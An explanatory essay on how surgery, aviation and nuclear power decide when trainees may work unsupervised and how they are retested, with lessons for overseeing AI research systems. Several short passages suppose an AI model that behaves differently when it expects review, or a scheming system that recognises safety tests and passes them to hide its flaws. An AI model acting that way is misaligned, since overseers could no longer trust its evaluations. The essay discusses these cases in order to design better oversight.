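The study compared residents operating without a scrubbed attending to attendings working alone in 101,130 matched pairs, and to residents with a scrubbed attending in 137,749. In both comparisons, the odds of death within 30 days differed by about 3 percent, which could easily be chance, though the margins of error allow a difference of up to about 12 percent. Complications hardly differed either. Residents without a scrubbed attending took longer than attendings alone (a median of 80 minutes against 70), but were slightly faster than residents with one (71 against 73).

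Unsupervised residents in a British study had even less oversight, with no senior surgeon in the room. Goh, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture*, followed patients aged 60 and over at 77 hospitals for four months. Of the 24,067 operations for which the surgeon and level of supervision were known, consultants (the British equivalent of attendings) did 12,702. Residents did 8,309 with a consultant present and 3,056 without.

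After adjustment for differences between the patients, death rates were practically the same whether or not a consultant was present. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates in the two groups, was 1.01, with a margin of error from 0.88 to 1.16. Quality of life was also similar. Repeat operations were needed by 1.7 percent of patients when residents operated unsupervised, compared with 3.3 percent when a consultant was present.

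### Who gets left to the resident

Consultants decide which patients to leave to a resident, so these results don't show that the consultants were useless or that they caused the repeat operations. The characteristics that Goh and colleagues recorded before surgery show how different the two groups of patients were.

| Before the operation | Resident supervised | Resident unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
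| Healthy, or with only mild illness | 21.4% | 28.9% |
| Illness that constantly threatens life, or near death | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Renal failure | 9.3% | 6.1% |
| Cognitive impairment | 34.4% | 30.3% |
| Displaced fracture of the femoral neck | 65.8% | 48.6% |
| Simple trochanteric fracture | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| Unstable trochanteric fracture | 12.1% | 18.9% |

The unsupervised residents had healthier patients, but their fractures were not always simpler, as the last row shows. (Trochanteric fractures are just below the neck of the thighbone.) Goh and colleagues adjusted for many such differences, but their adjusted results suggest that others remained. Patients of unsupervised residents had less than half the rate of acute kidney injury and little more than half the rate of heart attacks. The consultant's absence is unlikely to have prevented heart attacks. Consultants probably stayed for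 patients who looked frail in ways that the hospital's form did not capture.

Goh and colleagues acknowledge this selection and say that their findings do not prove that all residents can operate unsupervised. But they go too far in saying that the results "refute" worries about the quality of British training. The study is good evidence for the narrower claim that consultants were not leaving residents alone with patients who then died for lack of a senior surgeon.

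Rescue by a supervising surgeon causes a second bias. In *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes*, Kumar, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied heart operations at a British hospital that lets residents operate independently only in their last months of training. Residents completed 803 operations with no consultant scrubbed at any stage. Before matching, 0.7 percent of the residents' patients died in the hospital, compared with 3.1 percent of the consultants' patients, who were at higher risk. After matching, 6 of the residents' patients and 12 of the consultants' died, a difference that chance could explain.

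But in another 114 operations, about one in eight of the 917 that began without a scrubbed consultant, a consultant scrubbed in partway because of complications or to speed up the operation. Kumar and colleagues left these out of the autonomous group, so an operation that went badly could drop out of the group whose safety the study was measuring. The VA data have the same weakness, since an operation counts as scrubbed if the attending scrubbed at any point. A fairer test would classify each operation by the supervision planned at the start.

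Kashner and colleagues point out a further limit of the matched VA study. It estimates whether the patients whose operations attendings left to residents would have done better if the attendings had scrubbed. As far as anyone can tell, they would not have. The study does not show what would have happened if attendings had also stepped back from the far larger number of operations for which they scrubbed.

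Kashner and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the residents' operations to estimate the effect of having an attending surgeon scrub in. Patients whose attending scrubbed in were sicker and had more complex surgery, and 1.5 percent of them died within 30 days, against 1.2 percent of the other patients. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers estimated that there would have been about 2 more deaths per 1,000 operations if the attendings had stayed out. Over 15 years, scrubbed attendings may have prevented some 13,700 deaths across the VA.

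That number is shaky because its margin of error runs from 270 to 28,800, and it depends on the model having captured every factor that leads attendings to scrub in. Kashner and colleagues were also federal employees assessing their own department's policy. Still, the direction of the effect is plausible, and it fits a meta-analysis, cited by the American College of Surgeons, in which supervision cut the risk of death by a third when inexperienced surgeons operated.

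The two VA results are compatible if attendings mostly step back where it does little harm and stay where they are needed. This is more encouraging for entrustment than the Milestones research, in which supervisors' ratings did not predict patients' deaths. A supervisor who is poor at scoring a resident's general ability may still be good at judging whether the resident can manage a particular patient that day.

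Some hospitals leave residents the harder cases. *Operative Exposure of a Surgical Trainee at a Tertiary Hospital in Kenya* describes consultants who took part in all the planned operations but left emergencies, the most critical cases, to residents. Even in the VA, Kunac and colleagues found that patients left to residents for routine general surgery were generally sicker and more often emergencies. A hospital that leaves residents alone because nobody senior is free has not made an entrustment decision, and the reassuring studies do not apply to it.

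### Whether graduates are ready

Residents who rarely operate without help may finish training without having learned to do so. The most quoted evidence is a 2013 survey of the directors of fellowships, the extra training that most American surgeons take after residency. According to the American College of Surgeons, the directors reported that 21 percent of new fellows were unprepared for the operating room, 30 percent could not remove a gallbladder by keyhole surgery, and 66 percent could not operate unsupervised for more than 30 minutes of a major procedure. Other summaries of the survey give 42 or 43 percent for the last item, so that figure is uncertain. No earlier survey is comparable, so the results can't show that graduates used to be better.

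Lazar and colleagues report that in another survey, 90 percent of younger surgeons felt they had been ready for practice, while senior surgeons thought more than half of their younger colleagues were not. Older surgeons may remember their own training as better than it was, and younger ones may not see the gaps in theirs. But nearly 60 percent of the younger group had done a fellowship, and a fifth of those said they did it partly because they felt unprepared.

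Skilled trainees don't get much more freedom, which is the clearest sign of a problem. Lazar and colleagues describe a study of cancer operations in which faculty rated both the trainee's performance and the level of supervision. Trainees who performed at a practice-ready level or better had the lowest level of supervision in less than a quarter of cases. National EPA ratings could therefore show that residents are becoming more ready to practice even if they aren't getting more independence.

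Robotic surgery allows a more exact measurement, because the machine records who is at the controls. In *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators*, senior residents did between 15 and 23 percent of the operation, depending on the measure. Caution is reasonable because lung surgery is dangerous, but doing about a fifth of an operation does not show that a resident can do all of it.

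### Safety now and competence later

The argument for autonomy accepts some risk to today's patients in exchange for better surgeons later. Suppose a resident does *n* extra operations without a scrubbed attending, each with an added risk of death *d*. Suppose this experience lowers the risk by *g* in each of the *N* operations the surgeon goes on to do. Autonomy then saves lives overall if

*N* × *g* > *n* × *d*.

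Kashner and colleagues estimate about 2 added deaths per 1,000 operations, so 100 extra operations would lead to an expected 0.2 added deaths. If the surgeon later performs 10,000 operations, the experience offsets those deaths once it prevents one death per 50,000 operations. That is a tiny improvement, since about 700 in 50,000 VA patients die within a month of a resident's operation.

The sum that makes autonomy look so beneficial depends on *g*, which none of these studies measured. They followed patients after their operations but did not follow the residents into practice. *g* could be close to zero if residents learn as much with a teacher scrubbed in beside them, or if new surgeons learn the rest from senior colleagues in their first job. The case for a larger *g* rests on surgeons' experience that making the decisions yourself teaches something that assisting does not. I find that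 believable, but the surveys on readiness are weak support for it.

The added risk *d* is also an average over very different operations. An attending who wants to give a resident more freedom would start with a hernia repair in a healthy patient, where the matched VA comparison suggests that *d* is near zero, so there is hardly a trade-off. The trade-off becomes significant when attendings extend that freedom to harder cases, as they eventually must if the resident is ever to do those cases alone.

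Supervised training can also carry risks. Kempen, van der Ende and colleagues (2025), in *Association of resident training with complication risk*, pooled 29 studies of hip and knee replacements. They found no overall increase in complications when residents took part, but deep infections occurred in 0.7 percent of those operations and 0.3 percent of the others. This might be because operations with residents take longer, or because sicker patients more often go to teaching hospitals.

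Even if resident autonomy saves lives on balance, individual attendings have reason to limit it. The attending is held responsible if a patient dies during the operation, while the benefit of the resident's experience goes to patients the resident will treat years later. Fear of blame would therefore lead to too much supervision even if every attending judged residents' skill perfectly. The current patient doesn't receive that later benefit either, and should at least know who will be operating.

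### When the trainee does not learn from the work

For an AI researcher, the gain *g* may largely disappear. Developers usually fix a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, before they deploy it. The system may keep notes on earlier tasks, but it may be no more skillful at its thousandth experiment than at its first. In that case, a laboratory can't justify the risk of leaving it unsupervised by arguing that practice will improve its skill.

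The laboratory could train the model on records of its work, so that it improves with experience somewhat as a resident does. But those records could come from supervised work. Surgeons believe that residents learn from carrying responsibility, but there is no obvious reason why a model would need to carry it in order to learn. Training also changes the model, so evidence about the old version may not hold for the new one.

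Part of the benefit of autonomy remains, because supervisors still learn about the trainee. The American College of Surgeons cites research in which a resident's performance in one operation was the best predictor of how much autonomy the resident got in the next. The robotic lung study suggests that attendings let senior trainees dissect the pulmonary artery, a high-risk step, after gaining confidence in them on simpler parts of the operation.

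This kind of knowledge could be more useful with AI than with residents, because a laboratory that tests a model learns something about every copy of it, while an attending learns only about the resident being watched. The number of later tasks that depend on the decision, *N*, could run into the millions. Any flaw that the test misses would also be in every copy.

Supervisors learn only if they find out how the work turned out. A death or an infection after an operation usually becomes apparent within weeks, but a flawed piece of alignment research may look fine for years. A laboratory that lets a system work alone on such hard-to-check tasks takes the risk and learns little. On tasks that people can check, the laboratory can let the system finish without help and then review the result before anyone relies on it. An attending surgeon can't do this, because an operation affects the patient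 as it happens. Such a trial could show what the system does without help at much lower risk, provided that the system doesn't behave differently when it expects a review.

The heart surgery study also points to a risk in how laboratories record an AI system's performance. If engineers step in whenever the system goes wrong, and the laboratory leaves those tasks out of the system's record of independent work, the record will look better than it should. The laboratory should count each of these interventions against the system.

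The old trade-off between safety and growth still applies to human researchers. They learn to judge experiments partly by running them, so junior researchers get less practice when a laboratory gives those tasks to an AI system. Keeping some of the work for people would slow the research, but otherwise the laboratory may run short of reviewers who can tell when the AI is wrong.

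## Airline pilots: first solo, repeated checks and concealed failures

An attending surgeon decides largely by personal judgment how much a resident may do alone. In American aviation, the law settles many more of these decisions, and pilots must keep taking tests for as long as they fly for an airline. Even so, pilots with long histories of failed tests have reached airline cockpits because their employers never saw their full records.

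### From first solo to the airline cockpit

Suppose a student is learning to fly a Cessna 172, a small single-engine airplane. Her flight instructor permits her to fly alone by signing an endorsement in her logbook. Under *Solo requirements for student pilots* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, she must first pass a knowledge test on the flying rules, the airspace around her airport, and the Cessna's characteristics and limits, and the instructor must go over every wrong answer with her. She must also train in 15 groups of maneuvers and procedures until the instructor judges her proficient. These include crosswind landings, simulated engine failures, and recovery from a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

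A student pilot's solo endorsement covers one make and model of aircraft and lapses after 90 days unless an instructor renews it. She can't fly alone at night until she has trained at night at the same airport and received a second endorsement. For longer solo trips, another rule in the eCFR requires her to obey any limits the instructor writes into the endorsement, such as a ban on flying in strong winds. Ten Cate and Taylor recommend similar limits and expiry dates for doctors in training, but a student pilot is legally bound by hers.

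After at least 40 hours of flying, a written test and a flight test, she can earn a private certificate, which lets her carry passengers but not fly for pay. Someone other than her instructor normally gives the flight test. An instrument rating then lets her fly in cloud, and a commercial certificate lets her work as a pilot. An airline transport pilot certificate usually requires 1,500 hours. To fly a large airplane she also needs a type rating, which covers a single type such as the Boeing 767.

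A newly hired airline pilot then flies real trips with a check airman, an experienced pilot authorized to test colleagues. *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water* (2020), an accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one such period. A first officer, or copilot, at the cargo airline Atlas Air flew 53 hours under supervision, more than twice the required 25. But many of those hours were on long overseas flights, and he made only eight landings. As with the minimum number of colonoscopies for medical trainees, completing the required hours did not prove skill.

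The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also restricts who may fly together. Two pilots who are each fit to fly can still make a weak crew if both are new to the airplane. Since the FAA's *Pilot Operating and Experience Requirements* (1995), either the captain or the first officer on an airline flight has normally needed 75 hours on the type. Under a further limit in the rule, as reproduced in LegalFix's *Pilot operating limitations and pairing requirements*, a captain who is not a qualified check pilot must make all takeoffs and landings at designated difficult airports and in poor visibility if the first officer has under 100 hours on the type.

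### Checks for as long as a pilot flies

Airline pilots take two kinds of recurring test. In a proficiency check, usually in a simulator, they handle emergencies such as an engine failure on takeoff. In a line check, a check airman watches a captain on an ordinary flight. LegalFix's *Proficiency checks* gives the intervals between checks that federal rules set for captains, and the same rules set longer intervals for first officers.

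| Requirement | Captain | First officer |
|---|---|---|
| Proficiency check | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
| Proficiency check or simulator course | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
| Line check | Every 12 months | None |

A pilot who fails a maneuver can receive extra training during the check and try it again. If the second attempt is also unsatisfactory, the airline can't use the pilot until he or she passes a new check. This is a sensible way to correct a lapse in skill, but the final result can hide how much help the pilot needed.

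Airlines can instead choose an Advanced Qualification Program, in which they design their own training and checks and show the FAA that these are at least as safe as the standard ones. They collect data on how crews perform and use it to revise the training. Crews fly some maneuvers, called "first look" maneuvers, before any briefing or practice, so the airline can see how much skill has faded since the last session. An ordinary check gives less information about fading because pilots know the date and can prepare.

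There is less evidence on how fast flying skills fade than these exact intervals suggest. In a 2014 study, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practiced them. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. A check that concentrates on handling the controls could miss this decline.

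Scheduled checks also give a poor idea of how pilots react to surprise, so a pilot can pass an honest, well-run check and still react badly when the same problem occurs unexpectedly. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in which pilots took 8.36 seconds on average to respond to an unexpected abnormal event, with a range of 1.9 to 18.2 seconds. When abnormal events occurred in the way pilots knew from training, their responses were more appropriate and varied much less.

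### Colgan Air 3407

On the night of February 12, 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 was approaching Buffalo, New York, when its speed dropped from about 180 to 131 knots in under half a minute. Neither pilot noticed in time. The control column began to shake, a warning that the airplane was close to a stall. The captain should have lowered the nose, but he pulled the column back. The airplane stalled and hit a house, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

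The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) names the captain's response as the probable cause. It also cites poor monitoring by both pilots, chatting during the descent, and the airline's procedures for setting speeds in icy conditions. Both pilots were probably tired, and the captain had spent at least one recent night in the crew room at Newark airport. The captain's training record is therefore only part of the explanation.

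| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 1991 | Instrument rating | Failed; passed 24 days later |
| May 2002 | Commercial certificate, single-engine | Failed; passed six weeks later |
| April 2004 | Commercial certificate, multiengine | Had to repeat the whole flight test; passed 20 days later |
| October 2005 | First check at Colgan | Passed after repeating normal and abnormal procedures |
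| October 2006 | Recurrent check at Colgan | Failed five items, including general judgment; requalified 15 days later |
| October 2007 | Promotion to captain and airline certificate | Failed a landing with a failed engine; passed three days later, by the FAA's records |

Colgan's application form asked whether he had ever failed a check. He mentioned only the first failure, explaining that he had missed one type of approach, received more instruction and then passed. A Colgan vice president later testified that the airline would have dismissed him if it had known his answer was incomplete.

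Any one of these failures would have been unremarkable. In 2008, 10.3 percent of applicants for an additional rating failed, as did 28.5 percent of applicants for a first commercial certificate and 9.4 percent of those adding a rating to one. If those rates applied to his first three failures, and failing were pure bad luck, the chance of failing all three would be

0.103 × 0.285 × 0.094 ≈ 0.0028,

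or about 1 in 360. Some pilots will be that unlucky, but an airline that knew of all three failures would have had good reason to look further.

The FAA had said in 2005 that multiple failures did not correlate with pilots' accident and incident records. This is a serious objection, because accident investigators see the pilots with bad records who crashed but not those who flew safely until retirement. But accidents are so rare that a real link could be hard to detect. The details of the captain's failures are better evidence than their number. At his previous airline, instructors had twice graded him unsatisfactory on approaches to a stall with the airplane set up for landing, much like the situation he faced near Buffalo. They had also noted repeated errors in holding speed and altitude.

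Colgan's own files were much less useful. The airline destroyed detailed paper records after entering the results in a computer system that did not store grades for each maneuver or instructors' comments. Some instructors and check airmen could not remember the details when investigators asked. Colgan retrained pilots on the items they had failed but did not follow up once they passed the next check. Each of the captain's problems therefore looked solved, and no one at Colgan was responsible for finding out why he kept having them.

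The NTSB had asked for fuller records in 1995, after finding that an airline's management had failed to identify and correct a pilot's deficiencies before a crash in North Carolina. The FAA replied that putting instructors' opinions in a permanent file might turn training into a punishment, when pilots should be able to learn from mistakes. The NTSB accepted this argument at the time, but after the Colgan crash it distinguished opinions from measured facts, such as a speed 10 knots too low. That answers the worry about unfair opinions, but a pilot who knows that his next employer will see every measured error may still treat training as an exam.

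### Atlas Air 3591

Ten years later, on February 23, 2019, an Atlas Air Boeing 767 carrying cargo for Amazon was descending toward Houston. Light turbulence probably knocked the first officer's wrist or watch against a switch that made the autopilot abandon the landing and climb. The engines sped up and the nose rose slightly. In cloud, acceleration can feel like tipping backward, and investigators concluded that this illusion led the first officer to push the nose down. He called out that they were stalling, although the instruments showed they were not. The captain had been talking to air traffic control and setting up the approach. He took hold of his own column about 15 seconds after the switch was pressed, but did not announce that he was taking over, and for about 10 seconds the two men pushed and pulled against each other. The airplane hit a marsh 32 seconds after the engines began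 to speed up, killing both pilots and a third riding along.

The illusion could have fooled other pilots, but the NTSB found that this first officer had struggled with surprises for years. He left CommutAir in 2011 and Air Wisconsin in 2012 without finishing initial training at either. At Trans States Airlines in 2014, he failed an oral exam, a flight test and a line check. In May 2017 he tried and failed to become a captain at Mesa Airlines. One Mesa check airman said the first officer could explain things well in the briefing room and did some expected tasks well, but in an unexpected situation he became extremely flustered and started pushing buttons.

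Atlas hired him two months after the failure at Mesa. He had left CommutAir and Air Wisconsin off his application and attributed the gaps to college, real estate work and a layoff from an airline. When asked about failed checks, he wrote that he had once had to redo an approach. The Colgan captain had given nearly the same answer. Admitting one small failure makes an applicant look candid and gives the interviewer something to discuss and forgive. Someone wrote "really nice" on his rating sheet, and both of Atlas's interview panels rated him "highly recommended".

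Atlas also missed a failure that he had not managed to hide. Mesa had recorded that he was "returning to FO" (first officer). Neither the outside agent who collected the records nor the human resources staff recognized this as a failed promotion, and they did not pass it on to the director of training. The records arrived after he had started training in the full-flight simulator. The law allowed this because it required an airline to review the records only before putting a pilot into service.

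His training at Atlas also went badly. He needed extra lessons before his oral exam and again before moving to the full-flight simulator, and then he failed the flight test for his type rating. The examiner doubted that he could recover enough mentally to finish the course. He passed after one day of extra training, and the instructor described the session as great.

Atlas had a program for watching pilots who struggled. The captain of the same flight had entered it in 2015 after his own training problems, and had completed it. But in 2016 the airline stopped putting pilots in the program automatically after a single failure, which left more to the judgment of the manager in charge of the Boeing 767 pilots. He thought the first officer might have done poorly because a hurricane had interrupted his training, he had family troubles, and an FAA inspector was watching the test. These explanations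 were reasonable for one bad month, but they would have been much less convincing to someone who knew that the first officer had also failed at four other airlines.

From then on he passed everything. A proficiency check seven months before the crash included recovery from a stall and from unusual attitudes, and he completed another simulator session in January 2019. He could learn procedures with enough practice, so he was most likely to pass checks that followed a familiar pattern.

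### A database of pilots' failures

From 1996, American airlines had to ask an applicant's employers from the previous five years for their records on the pilot. The airlines relied on applicants to name those employers, and did not have to check for failed FAA tests. They could request the FAA's records with the applicant's written consent, but an FAA official testified after the Colgan crash that only one or two airlines had contacted him about doing so.

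In 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to build a single electronic Pilot Records Database. The FAA missed an April 2017 deadline, and at the time of the Atlas crash the database held only the FAA's own records, which airlines could consult if they wished. The NTSB listed the delay as a contributing cause of the crash. According to Shepardson (2020), the FAA planned to publish its final rule in January 2021. It published the rule that June, and the database fully replaced the old system of requesting records in September 2024.

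Airlines and many other operators must now report pilots' training and check results, disciplinary actions and departures to the database. The duty to report starts when a new pilot begins company training, so a pilot can no longer hide a failure by resigning partway through. Before a pilot starts flying for an airline, the airline must review these records and the FAA's, which include failed tests for certificates and ratings. Pilots have to consent to the search, but they can't leave out an employer, because the records are linked to the pilot's certificate. They can read their own files and ask for corrections.

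The database would have shown Atlas the two airlines the first officer left out. The NTSB says nobody can know whether Atlas would then have turned him down. Someone still has to understand what the records mean, as the missed note from Mesa shows, and Atlas now has a member of its flight operations team read them. More complete records could also make instructors reluctant to fail a pilot, since the result may follow that pilot for an entire career.

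Federal law lets the FAA re-examine a pilot at any time, and it typically does so when an accident or incident raises doubts about the pilot's competence. It can also suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate. Pilots can appeal to the NTSB and normally keep flying until it rules. But if the FAA declares an emergency, the suspension or revocation takes effect immediately, and the NTSB has 60 days to decide the appeal. After a revocation, a pilot must usually wait a year before applying for a new certificate.

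These are strong powers, but the FAA needs a reason to use them. The Colgan captain and the Atlas first officer both held valid certificates when they crashed, and neither had a previous accident or incident on record. Their weaknesses were known mainly to instructors at separate airlines, each of whom had seen a small part of the pattern.

### What earlier failures add to a pass

A shared record helps an employer distinguish a bad day from a lasting weakness. Suppose that 2 percent of applicants have a lasting weakness and fail half of their first attempts at a test, while the others fail 15 percent of theirs. If the results are otherwise independent, the odds that an applicant who failed *k* tests out of *k* is one of the weak pilots are

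(0.02 / 0.98) × (0.50 / 0.15)<sup>*k*</sup>.

One failure raises the probability from 2 percent to about 6 percent, so hiring the applicant still looks reasonable. Four failures raise it to about 72 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much a pilot with four failures gains by admitting only one.

A pilot's failures can still matter after he passes a retest. Both weak and strong pilots will probably pass if an instructor has just spent a day drilling them on the maneuver they failed. The pass shows that a pilot can now do the maneuver when he expects it. Employers learn more from how often he needed such help and whether the same problem came back in a different airplane.

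An AI laboratory could easily repeat Colgan's mistake. When a model fails a safety test, engineers can train it on similar cases and run the test again, but a pass may then show only that the model has learned those cases. The laboratory should therefore keep a record of the original failure, the number of attempts and the changes made between them, and attach this history to later versions of the model. An outside body should hold a copy, because a company that wants to sell or deploy a model has much the same reason to leave out failures as a pilot looking for a job.

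Such a record would be most useful for weaknesses that a system can't hide. The Atlas first officer could lie about his employers, but he couldn't help panicking in the simulator, so he left evidence at one airline after another. A scheming AI system that recognized its tests might leave no such evidence, because it could behave well during them.

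## Nuclear reactor operators and the two-year requalification cycle

The Colgan and Atlas pilots took their certificates from one airline to the next, and their new employers didn't learn about most of their failures. A reactor operator in the United States can't take a license to another plant in this way, because it covers one plant and ends when the operator leaves the job. The plant tests its own operators every year, and government inspectors check whether the tests are adequate.

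### A license for one plant

Anyone who works the controls of a nuclear reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator of civilian nuclear power. eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* defines controls as equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction grows or dies down. An operator license lets its holder use the controls, and a senior operator license also lets its holder direct other operators. Trainees are exempt, but they may use the controls only while a licensed operator is present and directing them, which corresponds to level 2 on the medical scale.

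The license names the facility and the controls that the operator may use. It expires after six years, or sooner if the operator leaves or the plant no longer needs the operator to be licensed.

An experienced operator who moves to a plant of another design needs a new license. The physics is the same, but the alarms, cooling systems and emergency procedures may differ, so a habit that was safe at the old plant could be dangerous at the new one. The licensing exam therefore covers the plant's own systems and procedures as well as reactor theory. The NRC can waive the exam if the operator has worked at a comparable facility within the past two years and has learned the new plant's procedures.

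Applicants who fail can apply again after two months. They must wait six months after a second failure and two years after each later one. Each new application must describe the extra training the applicant has had since the last failure. The Colgan captain, by contrast, passed each of his retests within six weeks.

The NRC's judgments can also be wrong. *Commendable Effort* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes a case in which a licensing board ordered the agency to issue a senior operator license. In response, the NRC reviewed its whole licensing process to make it clearer and more consistent.

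### The two-year cycle

Licensed operators must keep requalifying. The cycle has five steps:

1. The plant designs a requalification program of at most 24 months, and the NRC approves it. When one program ends, the next must promptly follow.
2. Operators attend lectures and practice. The NRC's standard list has 27 operations and emergencies, from starting the reactor to losing its coolant. Operators practice 12 of them every year and the other 15 every two years, where they apply to the plant's design. With NRC approval, a plant can instead base the training on its own analysis of the job.
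3. Every calendar year, each operator takes an operating test.
4. At least once in each program, usually near the end, each operator takes a comprehensive written exam.
5. When the license comes up for renewal, the plant certifies that the operator has completed the program, and the NRC reviews the operator's record.

Operators must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter, a little over a tenth of full-time hours. An operator who falls short can't resume licensed work until she has spent 40 hours on shift under a licensed operator's direction, including a complete tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts. Regular shifts keep operators familiar with the plant, but they don't provide practice in emergencies when nothing goes wrong.

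### Testing individuals and crews

Most of that practice takes place in a simulator that copies the plant's own control room and uses the plant's procedures. The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), a manual for inspectors, describes a good operating test. Each operator takes part in at least two simulator scenarios. Every scenario has at least two critical tasks and at least five malfunctions, one of which occurs after the crew has begun its emergency procedures.

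A scenario might start with a faulty instrument and a failed pump. Then a pipe breaks and coolant escapes, so the crew shuts down the reactor and turns to the emergency procedures. An emergency cooling pump fails to start, and someone on the crew has to notice and start another in time.

Each operator also performs at least five shorter tasks individually. In at least two of these, the usual method doesn't work and the operator has to switch to another.

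The NRC calculates separate failure rates for individuals and crews. Suppose a plant tests 60 operators in 12 crews. If three operators fail some part of the exam, the individual failure rate is 5 percent. If three crews fail their scenarios, the crew failure rate is 25 percent, high enough for inspectors to record a deficiency. The plant would miss this problem if it looked only at individuals. The Atlas Air pilots, who pulled against each other, also failed as a crew. Likewise, testing an AI researcher alone would not show whether the people and other AI systems working with it catch its mistakes.

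When an operator fails, inspectors expect the plant to take her off licensed duties, retrain her and test her again. For the retest, the plant must change each written question from the original exam and at least one of its possible answers, and must change each task or simulated event enough that the correct response is different. An airline pilot, by comparison, may retry the same maneuver minutes after an instructor has explained what went wrong. Laboratories that retrain an AI model after a failed safety test could adopt the nuclear rule, since a model that has only memorized the right response would fail again.

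The plant must keep the operator's exams, answers and retraining records until her license is renewed. Colgan's files lacked this kind of detail.

### Inspecting the examiner

Until 1994, the NRC required each operator to pass an agency-run exam during every six-year license (NRC, 1994). It now normally accepts the plant's own results.

A plant has a conflict of interest because it sets and grades its own operators' tests. Every operator who fails leaves a gap in the shift schedule, and a high failure rate attracts inspectors, so the plant has reason to set easy tests. Inspectors therefore examine the tests as well as the results. Under the NRC's January 2025 procedure, a team of at least two spends about a week on site every two years. They review a complete written exam, at least ten individual tasks and at least four scenarios. They look for questions that are too easy, contain clues or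 have implausible wrong answers. They also watch operators take the test and decide whether they agree with the plant's grades.

The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2019) grades the findings by color, starting with green for the least serious and then white. These are the main thresholds for failure rates, which apply to individuals and crews separately:

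| Failure rate | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Over 20% | Inspectors record a performance deficiency |
| Over 40% | The plant receives a white finding, which leads to an extra inspection |
| 50% or more | The NRC may investigate the whole training program |

The 20 and 40 percent thresholds also apply to the share of flawed test items. If the NRC loses confidence in a plant's exams, it can run them itself.

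The NRC's *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2025) says that the thresholds rest on "expert judgement". It adds that experience has shown they work, but gives no figures. Inspectors collect failure rates from every plant each year, yet neither this document nor the inspection procedure gives national pass rates. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a failure rate of 20 percent is far worse than usual or only a little worse. Even a published pass rate of 98 percent would be hard to interpret, because it could come from excellent operators or easy exams.

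The NRC is now reducing these inspections. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) announces a 38 percent cut in routine inspection hours at reactors, including changes made in 2025 and security changes still proposed. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the changes narrow the inspection of requalification programs. The agency cites plants' improved performance since 2000. That is a fair reason to look for savings, but plants improved under the fuller inspections, which may have helped.

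### Keeping the test secret

A plant tests its crews in different weeks, so the first crews could tell the others what to expect. Under the NRC's checklist, the plant may reuse fewer than half of the questions, tasks and scenario events from earlier weeks. It must also lock or guard the simulator and keep operators who have finished a test item away from those who haven't.

These precautions matter because even partial leaks can be enough to pass a weak candidate. Suppose the pass mark is 80 percent and an operator would normally score 65 percent. If she learned the answers to half the questions from a colleague, her expected score would be

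0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 65% = 82.5%.

The NRC considers an exam compromised if any activity affected its fair and consistent administration, or would have done so if nobody had noticed. It doesn't matter whether anyone meant to cheat. For example, an operator who checks draft questions for the training department has an unfair advantage if she later gets the same questions in her own exam.

In the most serious case described in the 2025 document, several exam security failures affected most or all of a plant's operators. Inspectors found no sign that anyone had passed because of these failures or that they had led to errors in the plant, but still issued a white finding. The finding was reasonable because the exams could no longer show whether the operators were competent. At another plant, the exams repeated too many questions. Inspectors and the plant found that scores on the repeated parts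 were similar to scores on exams without repeats, and concluded that the repetition had made no difference.

AI laboratories have much the same problem, because a model's training data may accidentally include test questions. The NRC's definition is useful because it focuses on damage to the test rather than blame. A laboratory could also copy the comparison of scores by testing the model on old questions and newly written ones. A much better score on the old ones would suggest a leak.

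### What passing can predict

The NRC's confidence in requalification depends on simulator performance predicting performance in the plant. The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process (SDP)* (2011) gives the staff's position that exam performance does indicate how operators will perform in the plant, and compares the exams to the routine tests that show whether safety equipment works. The comparison is only partly right, because operators in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong, while a pump works the same way whether or not it is being tested. As with pilots, operators who respond well to an expected emergency may not respond as well to a surprise.

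Serious accidents are so rare that an accident-free record is weak evidence that operator training works. If each reactor averaged one serious accident per 10,000 years of operation, a hundred reactors running for 25 years would have a 78 percent chance of no accident. If poor training doubled the accident rate, the chance would still be 61 percent.

Smaller events provide some evidence of how operators would perform in an emergency. Inspectors watch operators at work in the real control room, especially during startups, shutdowns and unplanned events, and check whether the plant revises its training after mistakes. These inspections can reveal poor communication or careless use of procedures before an emergency.

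The scheme therefore shows that, within roughly the past year, each operator has handled a sample of known emergencies in a close copy of the control room, both individually and with a crew. That is much better evidence than years of service. But it doesn't show how often operators would succeed in a real emergency, or what they would do in one that the simulator's designers didn't anticipate.

### Plants that need less from their operators

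The NRC already requires less of operators at lower-risk reactors. At research and other non-power reactors, operators need only four hours on shift per quarter to keep a license active, and six supervised hours to reactivate it.

Part 53, a new set of rules, takes this further for new reactors. It took effect on April 29, 2026, and its use is optional, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* (2026). Its requirements for operators depend on whether the plant needs people to prevent harm in an accident.

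If it does, operators still need individual licenses. Under eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, they must take a complete requalification exam at least every 24 months, and the plant must remove anyone who fails until that person has retrained and passed. But Part 53 does not separately require a yearly operating test, and each plant proposes its own way to keep operators in practice instead of having them work a fixed number of shifts.

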